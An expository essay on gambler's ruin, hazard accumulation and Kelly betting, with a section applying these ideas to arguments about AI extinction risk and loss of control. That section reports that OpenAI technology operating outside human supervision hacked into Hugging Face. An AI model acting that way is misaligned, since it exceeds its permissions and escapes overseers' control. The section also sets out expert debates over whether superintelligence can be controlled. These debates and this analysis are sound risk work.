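# Gambler's ruin, ergodicity and the avoidance of unrecoverable catastrophe

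## Unrecoverable outcomes and repeated exposure

Gambler's ruin is an old problem in probability theory about a player who bets repeatedly from limited funds and must stop when the money runs out. A small chance of losing everything can become a near certainty if the risk is taken enough times. Insurers use the same mathematics to decide how much capital to hold, and investors use it to decide how much of their money to stake at once. In recent years it has also come up in arguments about artificial intelligence, because some researchers think advanced AI could cause human extinction, which would be irreversible.

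Russian roulette, played with one round in a six-chamber revolver, is the simplest case. If six people each play once, five survive on average. If one person plays repeatedly, spinning the cylinder before each pull, his chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. The five-in-six survival rate for a single pull is therefore a bad guide to the prospects of somebody who keeps playing. Nassim Taleb makes the same point with a casino in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020). If a hundred people go to gamble, their average result gives a fair estimate of the house's edge. But if one person gambles day after day and loses everything on day 28, he cannot play on day 29.

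### Expected value and expected utility

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a host pays $1 million to anyone who plays one round of Russian roulette and lives. If death counts as zero dollars, the expected payout is 5/6 of $1 million, or about $833,000. Most people would still refuse, reasonably, because the calculation counts only money and leaves out what they care about most, which is staying alive.

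Expected utility fixes this by taking the same sum over how much each outcome matters to the chooser, which need not be proportional to its size (a second million usually matters less than the first). Suppose the prize has a utility of 1 for the player and death has a utility of −L. The gamble then has an expected utility of 5/6 − L/6, which is positive only if L is below 5. A player who thinks death is more than five times as bad as the million is good should therefore decline.

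In a casino, an expected value can be read as the average result per play over many plays. The University of Pittsburgh's course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* work through a game with an expected value of −$0.0463 a play, so someone who makes a hundred plays loses $4.63 on average. This reading assumes that the player is still there for the hundredth play. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014), by the physicists Ole Peters and Murray Gell-Mann, gives a more general definition of expected value as an average over a collection of parallel trials, which may be real or imagined.

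For human extinction, an expected value is an average over imagined trials. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) calculates that a research effort that lowers the probability of extinction by AI by 0.1 percent would save over eight million lives in expectation. The effort changes nothing in 999 of every thousand imagined worlds and saves everybody in the remaining one, so there is no possible outcome in which it saves eight million people.

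Russian roulette has the same structure if a single trigger pull decides the outcome for all six players. The expected number of deaths is still one, but there is a five-in-six chance that everyone lives and a one-in-six chance that everyone dies, leaving no one to carry on. Extinction risk has this shared form, and much of the literature on ruin is a debate over whether expected value, properly specified, already captures the difference between separate and shared risks.

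### Exposure, hazard and the sum of small chances

An exposure is one occasion on which ruin could happen, such as a bet, a year or a launch. The hazard is the probability of ruin in one exposure, given survival so far. In Russian roulette with one round in six chambers, if the player spins the cylinder only before the first pull, the hazard is 1/6 on the first pull, 1/5 on the second, 1/4 on the third, and 1 on the sixth, because fewer chambers remain that could hold the round. If he spins before every pull, the hazard stays at 1/6.

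Disaster planners use "hazard" and "exposure" differently. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, gives their formula as risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, where hazard is the probability of the harmful event and exposure is the value of what it could damage.

Let p be the hazard, the same on every exposure, and let the exposures be independent, so that the result of one gives no information about the next. The chance of surviving one exposure is 1 − p. The chance of surviving n of them is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the chance of ruin somewhere in n exposures is

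1 − (1 − p)^n.

Ruin becomes more likely than not once (1 − p)^n, the chance of surviving n exposures, falls below one half, which happens when n exceeds ln 2 / −ln(1 − p). For small p, the denominator is almost exactly p, and ln 2 is about 0.69, so the chance of ruin passes one half near 0.69/p exposures.

At a hazard of 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.99 to the hundredth power, or 37 percent, so the chance of ruin is 63 percent. Adding the yearly hazards would give 100 percent, which is too high because it counts ruin in year 80 even in histories where ruin had already come in year 12. The chance of ruin reaches one half after about 69 years. At a hazard of 1 in 10,000 per exposure, which most people would call negligible, it passes one half after about 6,930 exposures. That takes about nineteen years if the exposure is daily and longer than recorded history if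 it is yearly.

| Hazard per exposure | Exposures until ruin is more likely than not | Chance of ruin after 100 exposures | Chance of ruin after 1,000 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 4 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 100 | 69 | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 6,930 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The number of exposures therefore matters as much as the hazard of each one, and people are bad at counting exposures. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that people go wrong by treating a risk as a "one-off." Someone accepts a tiny risk of ruin because it will happen only once, survives, and then meets another risk of the same kind. The same reasoning justifies accepting that risk and every later one. They conclude that such a person eventually goes bust with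 probability 1, which follows if the hazard stays constant, but not if it shrinks fast enough from one exposure to the next.

### Losses that end the game

In probability theory, an absorbing state is one that a process cannot leave once it has entered. An absorbing state can be desirable, like the last square of Snakes and Ladders, which players try to reach. Ruin means entering a bad absorbing state, one that ends all further gains.

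Ruin is an absorbing loss, one that no amount of money or time can repair, and it has little to do with the size of the loss. A gambler who starts with one dollar and loses it is out of the game as completely as one who loses a fortune. A gambler who starts with $1,000 and loses $900 can still bet the last hundred, and four wins in a row with everything staked at even odds would put him ahead. Some losses, such as a felled old-growth forest or a burned city, can be repaired but take a very long time. These deserve separate attention because exposure continues during the repair, when the reserves are lower, just as a gambler down to his last hundred dollars is much closer to zero than he was.

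Whether a loss is absorbing also depends on how broadly one defines the game. Taleb and Read's group uses the bankrupt gambler and the extinct species as its two standard cases, but notes that the gambler may find work and come back with new money. His ruin is absorbing only within the casino, whereas a species has no wider setting in which it can recover from extinction. The group adds that destroying a whole system does more than ten times the harm of destroying a tenth of it, because the undamaged nine-tenths can rebuild and a completely destroyed system cannot.

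Extinction is the clearest example of an outcome of advanced AI that people claim would be absorbing. Hundreds of AI scientists and industry figures signed a 2023 statement that called for treating it as seriously as pandemics or nuclear war. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theoretic study of rival states, adds two more: the permanent loss of human control and the irreversible subversion of global institutional stability. These two are absorbing only if they really are permanent or irreversible, and people have lost control of AI systems and regained it. In 2026, according to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, OpenAI technology operating outside human supervision hacked into Hugging Face, a repository of AI models. OpenAI later halted training of its latest models for two weeks and resumed under tighter controls. People could not regain control of an AI that could prevent every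 attempt to correct it, so the dispute about loss of control is partly about whether anybody would be able to reverse it. Forecasters also give the wider class of AI catastrophes higher odds than extinction alone, so a quoted probability of "AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret without knowing which outcomes it counts.

### One launch or many exposures

*Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, an August 2023 article in the magazine Nautilus by the lawyer and philosopher Tam Hunt and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, is a well-known use of the roulette comparison for AI. Hunt and Yampolskiy (2023) argue that nobody can control a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, because control requires people to explain the system's choices, predict them, and verify both the explanations and the predictions. Present systems are black boxes, so the explanations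 are missing, and predicting exactly what a much smarter system will do would take an intelligence equal to its own. People would therefore have nothing to verify. At best they would get "safer AI" rather than safe AI, with only probabilistic confidence in it, which Hunt and Yampolskiy think unacceptable at such stakes. They write that building even "safer AI" is playing Russian roulette with humanity, "but with a live round in almost every chamber."

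The comparison is still in use. In February 2026, the computer scientist Stuart Russell told AFP that governments were letting private companies play "Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (*AI arms race risks human extinction warns top computing expert*, The Jakarta Post, 2026). In his version, the players risk everyone else's lives as well as their own. Critics of the comparison include the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who cites Hunt and Yampolskiy in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) and thinks risky surgery on a dying patient is a better analogy.

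Russian roulette is usually played with one live round and repeated pulls of the trigger. In Hunt and Yampolskiy's version, nearly all the chambers are loaded, so the number of pulls hardly matters. With five rounds in six chambers, the first pull kills 83 percent of the time, and further pulls can add little to the risk. On the first reading of ruin in the AI debate, a single launch likewise has a large chance of ending everything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns against building smarter-than-human AI, takes this view in *The Problem* (2024). Its research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops such AI this decade.

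The second reading is a long series of exposures with a small chance of ruin in each. It appears in the same Nautilus article, in the claim that safety has to hold for every decade of a future that may last billions of years. Yampolskiy used it again in September 2026 on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), when he compared safe superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine because it would have to "never, ever have a single slip up," however capable it became and whoever attacked it. On this reading, the conclusion would follow even if the hazard on any given day were tiny, as long as exposure continued and the hazard did not fall. Evidence that a system behaved well at launch would greatly weaken the argument on the first reading but do very little to weaken it on the second.

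Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, put the risk that AI kills all humans at more than 10 percent over the next decade, according to Prothom Alo. That estimate could describe either a single risky event or a steady hazard. Suppose the risk is exactly 10 percent. If it all comes from a single launch that will happen within the decade, the risk over a century is also 10 percent. If it comes from a steady hazard of a little over 1 percent a year, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

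*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) has names for the two cases, taken from an earlier book of Bostrom's. A state risk, such as the risk of an asteroid strike, accumulates for as long as one stays in a given condition. A transition risk, or step risk, is a spike that comes with a single event. The paper classes the first superintelligence as a step risk, because afterwards either the catastrophe has happened or the superintelligence could prevent all further ones. I find the second half of that doubtful as a general rule

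A successful launch may leave several systems running, each able to fail later, in which case it leads to a new state with its own hazard. Bostrom allows that there may be no single launch, only a series of incremental advances and deployments, but he expects the lessons of the one-launch model to carry over.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) shows how much can depend on whether a risk is treated as a single event or a steady hazard. It counts a superintelligence as one more entity able to end civilization, on top of the N people who already can. If every entity has the same small, independent hazard, the time until ruin becomes more likely than not is proportional to 1/N, so each added entity makes less difference. A superintelligence a hundred times as dangerous as a molecular biologist is then equivalent to adding 100 biologists to an existing 3,000, which shortens that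 time by about 3 percent. One input is a 2008 survey that gave a 5 percent chance of a superintelligence killing a billion people before 2100. The paper divides this by 92 years to get a steady rate of about 0.05 percent a year, but the people surveyed may well have had a single event in mind. Anyone who thinks the risk comes from a single launch will reject the calculation at that step.

The formula also fails when the risks are not independent. Suppose two companies each launch a system with a 10 percent chance of ruin. If the chances are independent, the total risk is 19 percent. If both launches depend on one unknown fact, such as whether a shared training method produces controllable systems, the total is still 10 percent. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) analyzes how this affects incentives in a game where two developers each decide whether to let an AI improve its own abilities.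 A developer gains 1 from its own project and nothing from its rival's, and each project brings an expected harm r that falls on both. Let r be 3/2. If the harms add up, a developer whose rival has gone ahead gets −3/2 by staying out and −2 by joining, so it should stay out. If the second project adds no harm, staying out still yields −3/2 but joining yields −1/2, so it should join. The second case is closer to the argument people sometimes give for going ahead, which is that somebody else will do it anyway, so the danger is there regardless and one may as well have the benefits.

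A slower path to ruin fits neither reading. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) contrasts a single decisive event with the accumulative hypothesis, on which many AI-caused harms interact and weaken the systems that society depends on until they fail. On this hypothesis, each harm raises the risk from the next, whereas the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n assumes that the risk p is the same at every exposure.

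## When ruin is certain and when it is not

A gambler's hazard on each bet depends on how much money he has left. If he stakes one unit at a time, he can go bust on the next bet only when he is down to his last unit, and with a hundred units he needs at least a hundred bets to lose everything. His overall chance of ruin therefore can't be found by multiplying a fixed survival probability by itself, and calculating it was one of the first hard problems in probability theory.

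### The problem Pascal set for Fermat

Blaise Pascal put the gambler's ruin problem to Pierre de Fermat in 1656. Two players throw three dice. One scores a point whenever the dice total 11, the other whenever they total 14, and no other throw counts. A player who scores while his opponent has points takes one of them away instead of adding one to his own score, so only one player can have points at a time. The first to reach 12 wins. According to *Theory of Probability. A Historical Essay* (2018), this was the first discussion of the problem.

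Pierre de Carcavi, a friend of Fermat's, described the exchange that September in a letter to the Dutch mathematician Christiaan Huygens, which appears in *Correspondence of Huygens Regarding Games of Chance* (2009). Pascal had doubted that Fermat could solve the problem, but Fermat answered at once that the player with 11 could wager 1,156 to 1 on himself and not 1,157 to 1.

Huygens replied two weeks later with a rule for all games of this kind. Three dice can make 11 in 27 ways and 14 in 15 ways, a ratio of 9 to 5. The odds of winning the game are these two numbers, each raised to the power of the number of points needed to win. In this game they are 9^12 to 5^12, or about 1,156.8 to 1, which lies between Fermat's two limits. A moderate advantage on each throw becomes an overwhelming one over the whole game. The player with 11 wins 64 percent of the throws that count but 99.9 percent of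 the games. If the totals are 13 and 17, odds of 7 to 1 on each throw become 13,841,287,201 to 1, which Huygens admitted would at first seem "rather strange."

Huygens's *De Ratiociniis in Ludo Aleae*, a 1657 treatise on games of chance, ends with the same problem in a new form. Each player starts with 12 tokens and hands one over whenever the opponent's total comes up, and play stops when one player holds all 24. Later writers called it the gambler's ruin problem because a player in this version loses by running out of tokens.

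### The chance of ruin before reaching a target

In the general version, a gambler starts with i units. On each bet he wins one unit with probability p or loses one with probability q = 1 − p, and earlier results have no effect on later ones. He stops when he has N units or none. The path of his fortune is a random walk. Let r_i be his chance of ending with nothing.

After a win he is in the same position as somebody who started with i + 1 units, and after a loss he is in the position of somebody who started with i − 1. The lecture notes *Gambler's ruin* therefore have

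r_i = p·r_(i+1) + q·r_(i−1),

with r_0 = 1, because a gambler with nothing has already lost, and r_N = 0, because a gambler with N units has already stopped. Since p + q = 1, the left side is the same as p·r_i + q·r_i, and rearranging gives

r_i − r_(i+1) = (q/p) × (r_(i−1) − r_i).

Each difference is the protection that one more unit buys, meaning the amount by which it lowers the chance of ruin. So every further unit buys q/p times as much protection as the one before. If the first unit buys an amount d, the next buys d(q/p), the next d(q/p)^2, and so on. All N units together bring the chance of ruin down from 1 to 0, so their contributions add up to 1. A gambler with i units still lacks the protection of the other N − i, and his chance of ruin is their share of the total:

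r_i = [(q/p)^i + … + (q/p)^(N−1)] / [1 + (q/p) + … + (q/p)^(N−1)].

In a fair game q/p is 1, so every term is 1 and the chance of ruin is (N − i)/N, or

r_i = 1 − i/N.

In any other game, the usual formula for adding up a geometric series gives

r_i = [(q/p)^i − (q/p)^N] / [1 − (q/p)^N].

Sigman (2009), in *Gambler's Ruin Problem*, derives the same result using the chance of winning, 1 − r_i. Pulskamp (2009), in *Solution to Huygen's Fifth Exercise*, solves the same recursion for Huygens's tokens. The weaker player, who has p = 5/14 and starts with 12 of the 24 tokens, wins about one game in 1,158, which agrees with the odds Huygens found.

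In a fair game, a gambler's risk of ruin rises with his target. If he starts with 10 units, he has a 50 percent chance of going bust before he reaches 20, a 90 percent chance before he reaches 100, and a 99 percent chance before he reaches 1,000. He loses nothing on average, since a 1 percent chance of 1,000 units is worth 10, but if many gamblers play for 1,000, about 1 percent of them end up with all the money.

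### Playing without a stopping point

Now suppose the gambler drops his target and plays for as long as he has money, which amounts to letting N grow without limit. In a fair game i/N shrinks to zero, so the chance of ruin goes to 1. In a losing game the chance of ruin is higher still at every N, so it also goes to 1. In a favourable game q/p is less than 1, so (q/p)^N shrinks to zero and the formula reduces to

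r_i = (q/p)^i.

A gambler who wins 51 percent of his bets has a q/p of 49/51, or about 0.961. If he starts with 10 units, his chance of ever going bust is 0.961^10, or 67 percent. If he starts with 100 units, it is 1.8 percent. Roughly every 17 additional units halves the chance. A much larger edge does little for a gambler who starts with almost nothing. In one of Sigman's examples, a gambler who wins 60 percent of his bets but starts with one dollar still has a two in three chance of going broke.

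Even when ruin is certain, it can take a long time, and the theorem does not specify when it will happen. A gambler with one unit and a fair coin has an even chance of going bust on the first toss, yet the average number of tosses before he goes bust is infinite, because a few runs last extremely long.

A gambler who means to play forever therefore needs an edge and a buffer that he allows to grow. At 51 percent he gains 0.02 units per bet on average, so after 10,000 bets he has typically added about 200 units, and his risk of ruin has fallen to almost nothing. Suppose instead that he starts with 100 units and spends everything he wins above that. A run of 100 losses would ruin him at any point, and the chance of such a run is tiny but never shrinks, so he is certain to go bust eventually despite his edge. On average it takes him about 63,000 bets.

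For an animal population, ruin is extinction. *Reflections on the extinction–explosion dichotomy* (Steel, 2014) discusses a theorem about populations that always have some chance of dying out later. Suppose that, for any given size, this chance stays above some fixed positive minimum whenever the population is below that size. The population is then certain either to die out or to grow without bound. The minimum can be arbitrarily small for large populations. In such models, a species therefore cannot survive forever while staying below a fixed size, however well it does in an ordinary year. An insurer can use the gambler's random walk too, with premiums as the wins and claims as the losses.

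### Hazards that no buffer softens

Reserves are no help in Russian roulette, where a rich player is exactly as likely to die as a poor one. For exposures of this sort, let h_1 be the hazard of the first exposure, h_2 the hazard of the second, and so on. The chance of surviving n exposures is

(1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_n).

As n grows, this product levels off above zero if the hazards add up to a finite number and none of them is 1. Otherwise it falls to zero.

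For any hazard h, 1 − h is at most e^(−h), so the product is at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards. If the sum grows without limit, the product goes to zero. If the sum is finite, then from some point on the hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of ruin from that point on cannot exceed their sum, so the chance of surviving the rest is at least one half. Only finitely many exposures come earlier, and the gambler can survive each of them, so the chance of surviving everything is positive. The exposures need not be independent, because each hazard is already conditional on survival so far.

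A constant hazard of 10 percent a year sums to infinity over endless years, so ruin is certain. If the hazard halves each year (10 percent, 5, 2.5 and so on), the sum is only 20 percent, and the chance of surviving forever is about 81 percent. Eubanks (2008) gives a convenient approximation in *Survival Strategies*, an analysis of what it would take for things from computer files to civilizations to last indefinitely. If each year's hazard is roughly b times the last, with b below 1, the total risk over an infinite future is about equal to the risk of 1/(1 − b) years at the starting hazard. Halving means b = 0.5, which gives two years, and the chance of surviving two years at 10 percent is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent.

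Ruin can be certain even if the hazard falls towards zero. Suppose the hazard at the nth exposure is 10 percent divided by n, so that it runs 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 percent and so on. These hazards add up to infinity because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … does: 1/3 and 1/4 together come to more than 1/2, and so do the next four terms, and the next eight. *Models for species evolution with random deaths* (2026) uses this fact to show that every species in its model dies out, even the fittest. At each step there is a fixed chance that one species, chosen at random from those alive, dies. The hazard to each species falls as the number of species grows, but that number grows by at most one per step, so the hazard at step n is at least some constant divided by n.

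A hazard can also fall steadily and still leave a chance of survival that is positive but too small to be useful. Steel gives the example of an accident whose probability drops each year by 1 percent of its current value. If the probability starts at 1 percent a year, the chance that the accident never happens is 37 percent, but if it starts at 10 percent, that chance is about 1 in 29,000.

| Hazard at successive exposures | Sum of hazards | Chance of surviving 100 exposures | Chance of surviving 1,000 | Chance of surviving for ever |
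|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% every time | infinite | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% … (10% divided by n) | infinite | 59% | 47% | 0 |
| 10%, then 1% lower each time | 10 | 0.14% | 0.0035% | 0.0035% |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% … | 0.2 | 81% | 81% | 81% |

Over the next thousand exposures, a hazard of 10 percent divided by n is much safer than the slow 1 percent decline, even though ruin is eventually certain under the first and not under the second. After a million exposures, the chance of survival under 10 percent divided by n is still 24 percent. Whether the hazards have a finite sum determines whether ruin is certain over an endless future, but it can be a poor guide to any period that people plan for.

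*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) assigns infinitesimal probabilities, which are greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number, to endless futures that ordinary probability gives a chance of zero. With hazards of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the chance of surviving n exposures is exactly 1/(n + 1), which shrinks to zero as n grows. The ordinary probability of surviving all of them is therefore zero, the same as for an endless run of heads. Infinitesimal probabilities allow such cases to be compared. For example, starting an endless run of coin flips one flip later doubles the chance that they all come up heads.

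### How copies and foresight lower a hazard

A buffer made of separate copies can turn a constant hazard into a falling one. In Eubanks's example, somebody stores data on a hard drive that has a 50 percent chance of failing in any year. He adds one drive a year and rebuilds any that fail, so he begins year n with n copies. He loses the data only if every drive fails in the same year, so the hazards are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. They add up to 1, and the data has a 29 percent chance of lasting forever. The number of copies does not need to grow exponentially.

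The calculation assumes that the drives fail independently. If some event, such as a comet hitting the planet, has a constant chance of destroying every copy at once, the data is certain to be lost eventually, however many copies there are. If that chance is 1 in 1,000 a year, the data has less than a 0.005 percent chance of lasting 10,000 years.

A civilization on a single planet has no spare copies, so it can lower its hazard only by learning to foresee dangers, and it has to keep getting better at this for as long as it wants to survive. Eubanks illustrates the difficulty with a game in which a player chooses each turn whether to play. Playing is safe on odd turns and fatal on even ones, except that odd multiples of 999 are also fatal. A population with varied habits survives turn 999 because some members happen to sit it out. A lone player who has learned to play only on odd turns dies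 on turn 999 unless he has found a reason to expect the exception.

### What the popular claim needs

Repeated exposure to a risk of ruin makes ruin certain if the exposures never stop and their hazards add up to infinity. Any hazard that stays above a fixed positive minimum, such as a constant one, meets the second condition. If the exposures do stop, the chance of ruin may be small, because somebody who gives up the activity avoids the later risks. People often leave out these conditions and say that any repeated risk of ruin is certain ruin, and Taleb rests his precautionary rule on "ruin theorems" of this kind.

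Steel proves a more general version, which he describes as a simple formulation of Murphy's law. It assumes only that, at every time, those who have survived so far have at least some fixed positive chance ε of ruin later, and it requires no minimum hazard for each exposure. Let x be the total chance of ruin and x_n the chance that it has happened by time n. Then x is at least x_n + ε(1 − x_n), because at least a share ε of the survivors will be ruined later. As n grows, x_n approaches x, so x must be at least x + ε(1 − x), which is possible only if x = 1.

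So anyone who thinks humanity has a real chance of surviving indefinitely has to expect the remaining risk to shrink towards zero. In the halving example, the total risk over the remaining future is about 0.02 percent after ten exposures. By the same proof, it is inconsistent to claim both that the eventual risk of extinction will always be at least 10 percent and that humanity might last for ever.

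Yampolskiy demands that a superintelligence never slip up, however long it runs. Whether it could meet that demand therefore depends on how the hazard would change over time. If the hazard were 1 percent a year for the first decade and halved every decade after that, the chance of never having a catastrophe would be about 82 percent. Such a decline would require people to keep learning to control these systems faster than the systems, or those who attack them, found new ways to cause harm, and the mathematics of ruin cannot predict whether they would.

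### Doubling the stake after each loss

Some gamblers think they can escape ruin by choosing their stakes cleverly. The best-known method, popular in 18th-century France, is to double the stake after every loss. The first win then recovers all the losses and adds a profit equal to the original stake. Since every losing streak eventually ends, the method seems to guarantee a gain.

Suppose a gambler with 63 units bets on red at an American roulette wheel, where he loses 20 times in 38. He stakes one unit and doubles his stake after each loss, so he can afford six bets, of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 units. A round ends when he wins, which leaves him one unit ahead, or when he loses all six bets and has nothing left. He goes bankrupt in 2.13 percent of rounds, so his average result is 0.9787 × 1 − 0.0213 × 63, a loss of 0.36 units per round. With 1,023 units he can cover ten losses in a row and goes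 bankrupt in only 0.16 percent of rounds, but he loses more when he does, and his average loss rises to 0.67 units per round.

Every bet on the wheel has a negative expected value, so any series of bets does too. Past spins do not help predict the next one, so the gambler cannot save his large stakes for the spins he will win. To turn his 63 units into 126 by doubling his stake after each loss, he has to win 63 rounds in a row, which has a chance of about 26 percent. Putting all 63 units on a single spin would give him a 47 percent chance. Betting one unit at a time would give him about 1 chance in 760, because he would make many more bets at a disadvantage.

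With a fair coin the gambler loses nothing on average, but he can still be ruined. If he starts with 63 units, he gains one unit in 63 rounds out of 64 and loses everything in the other. Keeping his winnings lets him cover longer losing streaks, but it does not prevent ruin. After k winning rounds he holds 63 + k units, and the chance that the next round brings a streak he cannot cover is at least 1/(64 + k). These chances shrink towards zero, but like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … they add up to infinity, so such a streak is certain to come eventually. Only a player with unlimited money, at a table with no maximum stake, could be sure of winning his one unit.

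## Choosing the size of a bet: the Kelly rule and all-or-nothing gambles

No system of stakes can make roulette profitable, because every bet loses money on average. A gambler with an edge can profit, but he has to choose how much to stake. Suppose he starts with $1,000 and bets on a coin that he calls correctly 75 percent of the time, winning as much as he stakes. Each dollar staked returns $1.50 on average, so staking everything every time gives him the highest average fortune. After five bets that average is $7,594, but he has a 76 percent chance of having nothing, because he keeps money only if he wins all five. After fifty bets the average is about $640 billion, but he has only a 1 in 1.8 million chance of having any money, in which case he has more than a quintillion dollars.

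### Bernoulli's logarithm

The St. Petersburg game is an older puzzle with the same form. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands tails. If that happens on toss N, he gets 2^N dollars. The chance of this is 1/2^N, so every possible N adds one dollar to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. Yet few people would pay even $50 to play.

Daniel Bernoulli's answer, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738, translated 1954), was that a player should go by expected utility instead of expected value. If utility is the logarithm of wealth, going from $1,000 to $2,000 adds as much utility as going from $1 million to $2 million. A player with no other money then values the St. Petersburg game at only $4.

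The logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so a person with logarithmic utility refuses any chance of losing everything, however small the chance and however large the prize. *The time resolution of the St Petersburg paradox* points out that Bernoulli also accepted Gabriel Cramer's idea of using the square root of wealth, which makes going broke only a finite loss of utility. The same paper justifies the logarithm by averages over time, an argument that is part of ergodicity economics.

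### Kelly's fraction

John L. Kelly, an associate of the information theorist Claude Shannon, reached the logarithm without a theory of what money is worth. His *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) describes a gambler with a private wire that brings him the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. He should bet everything if the wire never errs. If it sometimes errs, betting everything still gives the highest average fortune, but Kelly notes that this "would be little comfort," since a gambler who kept doing it would go broke with probability one.

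Suppose instead that he stakes the same share f of his money each time. He wins with probability p, loses with probability q = 1 − p, and collects b dollars for each dollar staked when he wins. A win multiplies his fortune by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. After W wins and L losses, a starting fortune V_0 has become

V = V_0 × (1 + bf)^W × (1 − f)^L.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over many bets the share of wins approaches p, so the growth rate per bet approaches

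G = p·ln(1 + bf) + q·ln(1 − f).

This is also the expected change in the logarithm of his fortune on a single bet, so the gambler who wants the fastest growth behaves exactly like one with Bernoulli's utility. G is highest where a slightly larger stake would add as much through the wins as it takes away through the losses:

pb/(1 + bf) = q/(1 − f).

Multiplying out and using p + q = 1 gives the Kelly fraction,

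f = p − q/b.

For a fair coin that pays 2 to 1, the Kelly stake is one quarter of the gambler's wealth. If the bet has no edge, the formula gives zero or less, and the gambler should not bet. As the prize b grows without limit, f approaches p, so the rule never stakes a larger share of wealth than the chance of winning.

For the gambler who is right 75 percent of the time at even odds, f is 0.75 − 0.25, or one half. In the long run his money grows by a factor of 1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 = 1.14 per bet. After five bets he has $3,052 on average, less than half the all-in gambler's average, but he always has something left. If he wins four of the five, he has $2,531. Kelly's wire carries 0.19 bits of information per bet, and 2^0.19 is also 1.14. Kelly's main result is that, at fair odds, the long-run growth factor per bet always equals 2 raised to the number of bits per bet.

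| Share staked on each bet | Average gain per bet | Long-run growth per bet | Chance of being behind after 20 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5% | 10.0% | 4% |
| 50% (Kelly) | 25% | 14.0% | 10% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% | 38% |
| 90% | 45% | −9.0% | 59% |
| 100% | 50% | −100% | 99.7% |

The average gain keeps rising with the stake, but long-run growth peaks and then turns negative. A gambler who always stakes more than about 84 percent of his fortune sees it shrink towards zero, even though he wins three bets out of four.

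Kelly compared his gambler only with others who also stake fixed shares of their money. Leo Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961) allowed rivals to adjust their stakes to past results and to the money they had left. Breiman proved that, for very large targets, no strategy reaches the target in fewer bets on average. He also proved that the ratio of any rival's fortune to the Kelly gambler's approaches a limit that averages at most 1, and that it goes to zero if the rival's betting does not come close to Kelly's over time. These results hold only in the long run. A gambler who has one toss left and needs to double his money has a 75 percent chance if he stakes everything and no chance if he stakes half.

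The Kelly rule also allows enormous losses. *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth* (Ziemba, 2016) notes that a gambler who does not borrow and can divide his money as finely as he likes can never go bankrupt, because he always holds something back. Ziemba reports a simulation of 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 percent of the stake. In a thousand runs starting with $1,000, the median Kelly gambler finished with $17,269, the unluckiest finished with $18, and about 13 percent failed to finish ahead. With half the Kelly stake, the median was $8,043, the worst result was $145, and fewer than 5 percent failed to finish ahead. Many people prefer this trade-off, and *Extreme risk neutrality isn’t always wrong* suggests that 0.2 to 0.5 of the Kelly stake suits most of them.

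### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson agreed that a Kelly gambler will almost certainly end up richer than a rival who stakes differently, but denied that this makes the rival's choice a mistake. In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), he showed that for a family of utility functions other than the logarithm, including the square root, the Kelly strategy is never optimal over any finite number of bets, and does not become a good approximation to the best one as the number grows.

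In letters to Ziemba, Samuelson illustrated the point with three investors. Tom's utility is the square root of his wealth, Dick's is the logarithm, and Harriet's is minus one divided by her wealth, which makes her the most cautious. On the 75 percent coin, Tom maximizes his expected utility by staking 80 percent of his money, Dick by staking 50 percent and Harriet by staking 27 percent.

Tom and Dick still prefer different stakes however long they play. Tom values the chance to stake 80 percent of his wealth as highly as a guaranteed gain of 25 percent per bet, and the chance to stake half as highly as a guaranteed 20 percent. This gap compounds with every bet, so the longer the game, the more he would lose, by his own standards, if he copied Dick. He knows that Dick will almost certainly finish ahead of him, but he stakes more because he puts a high value on the rare cases in which he wins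 far more than Dick. Samuelson, who was acting on his own taste for risk, conceded in *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (1979, reprinted 2011) that the logarithmic player would beat him with odds approaching certainty.

Ziemba replies that the objections are correct in theory but do not make the rule less useful. He cites Harry Markowitz, a founder of portfolio theory, who pointed out that the Kelly investor eventually moves ahead and stays ahead for ever, so it is fair to say that he "does better" in the long run. Markowitz added that this need not persuade an investor with a finite life who will soon need the money. He also showed that Samuelson is right if people's utility comes from final wealth, but that the Kelly rule is the best one in the limit if their utility comes from the growth rate they achieve. The long run can also exceed the time an investor has, since the Kelly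 investor may need a great many bets to pull ahead when the risks are high, according to *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance*.

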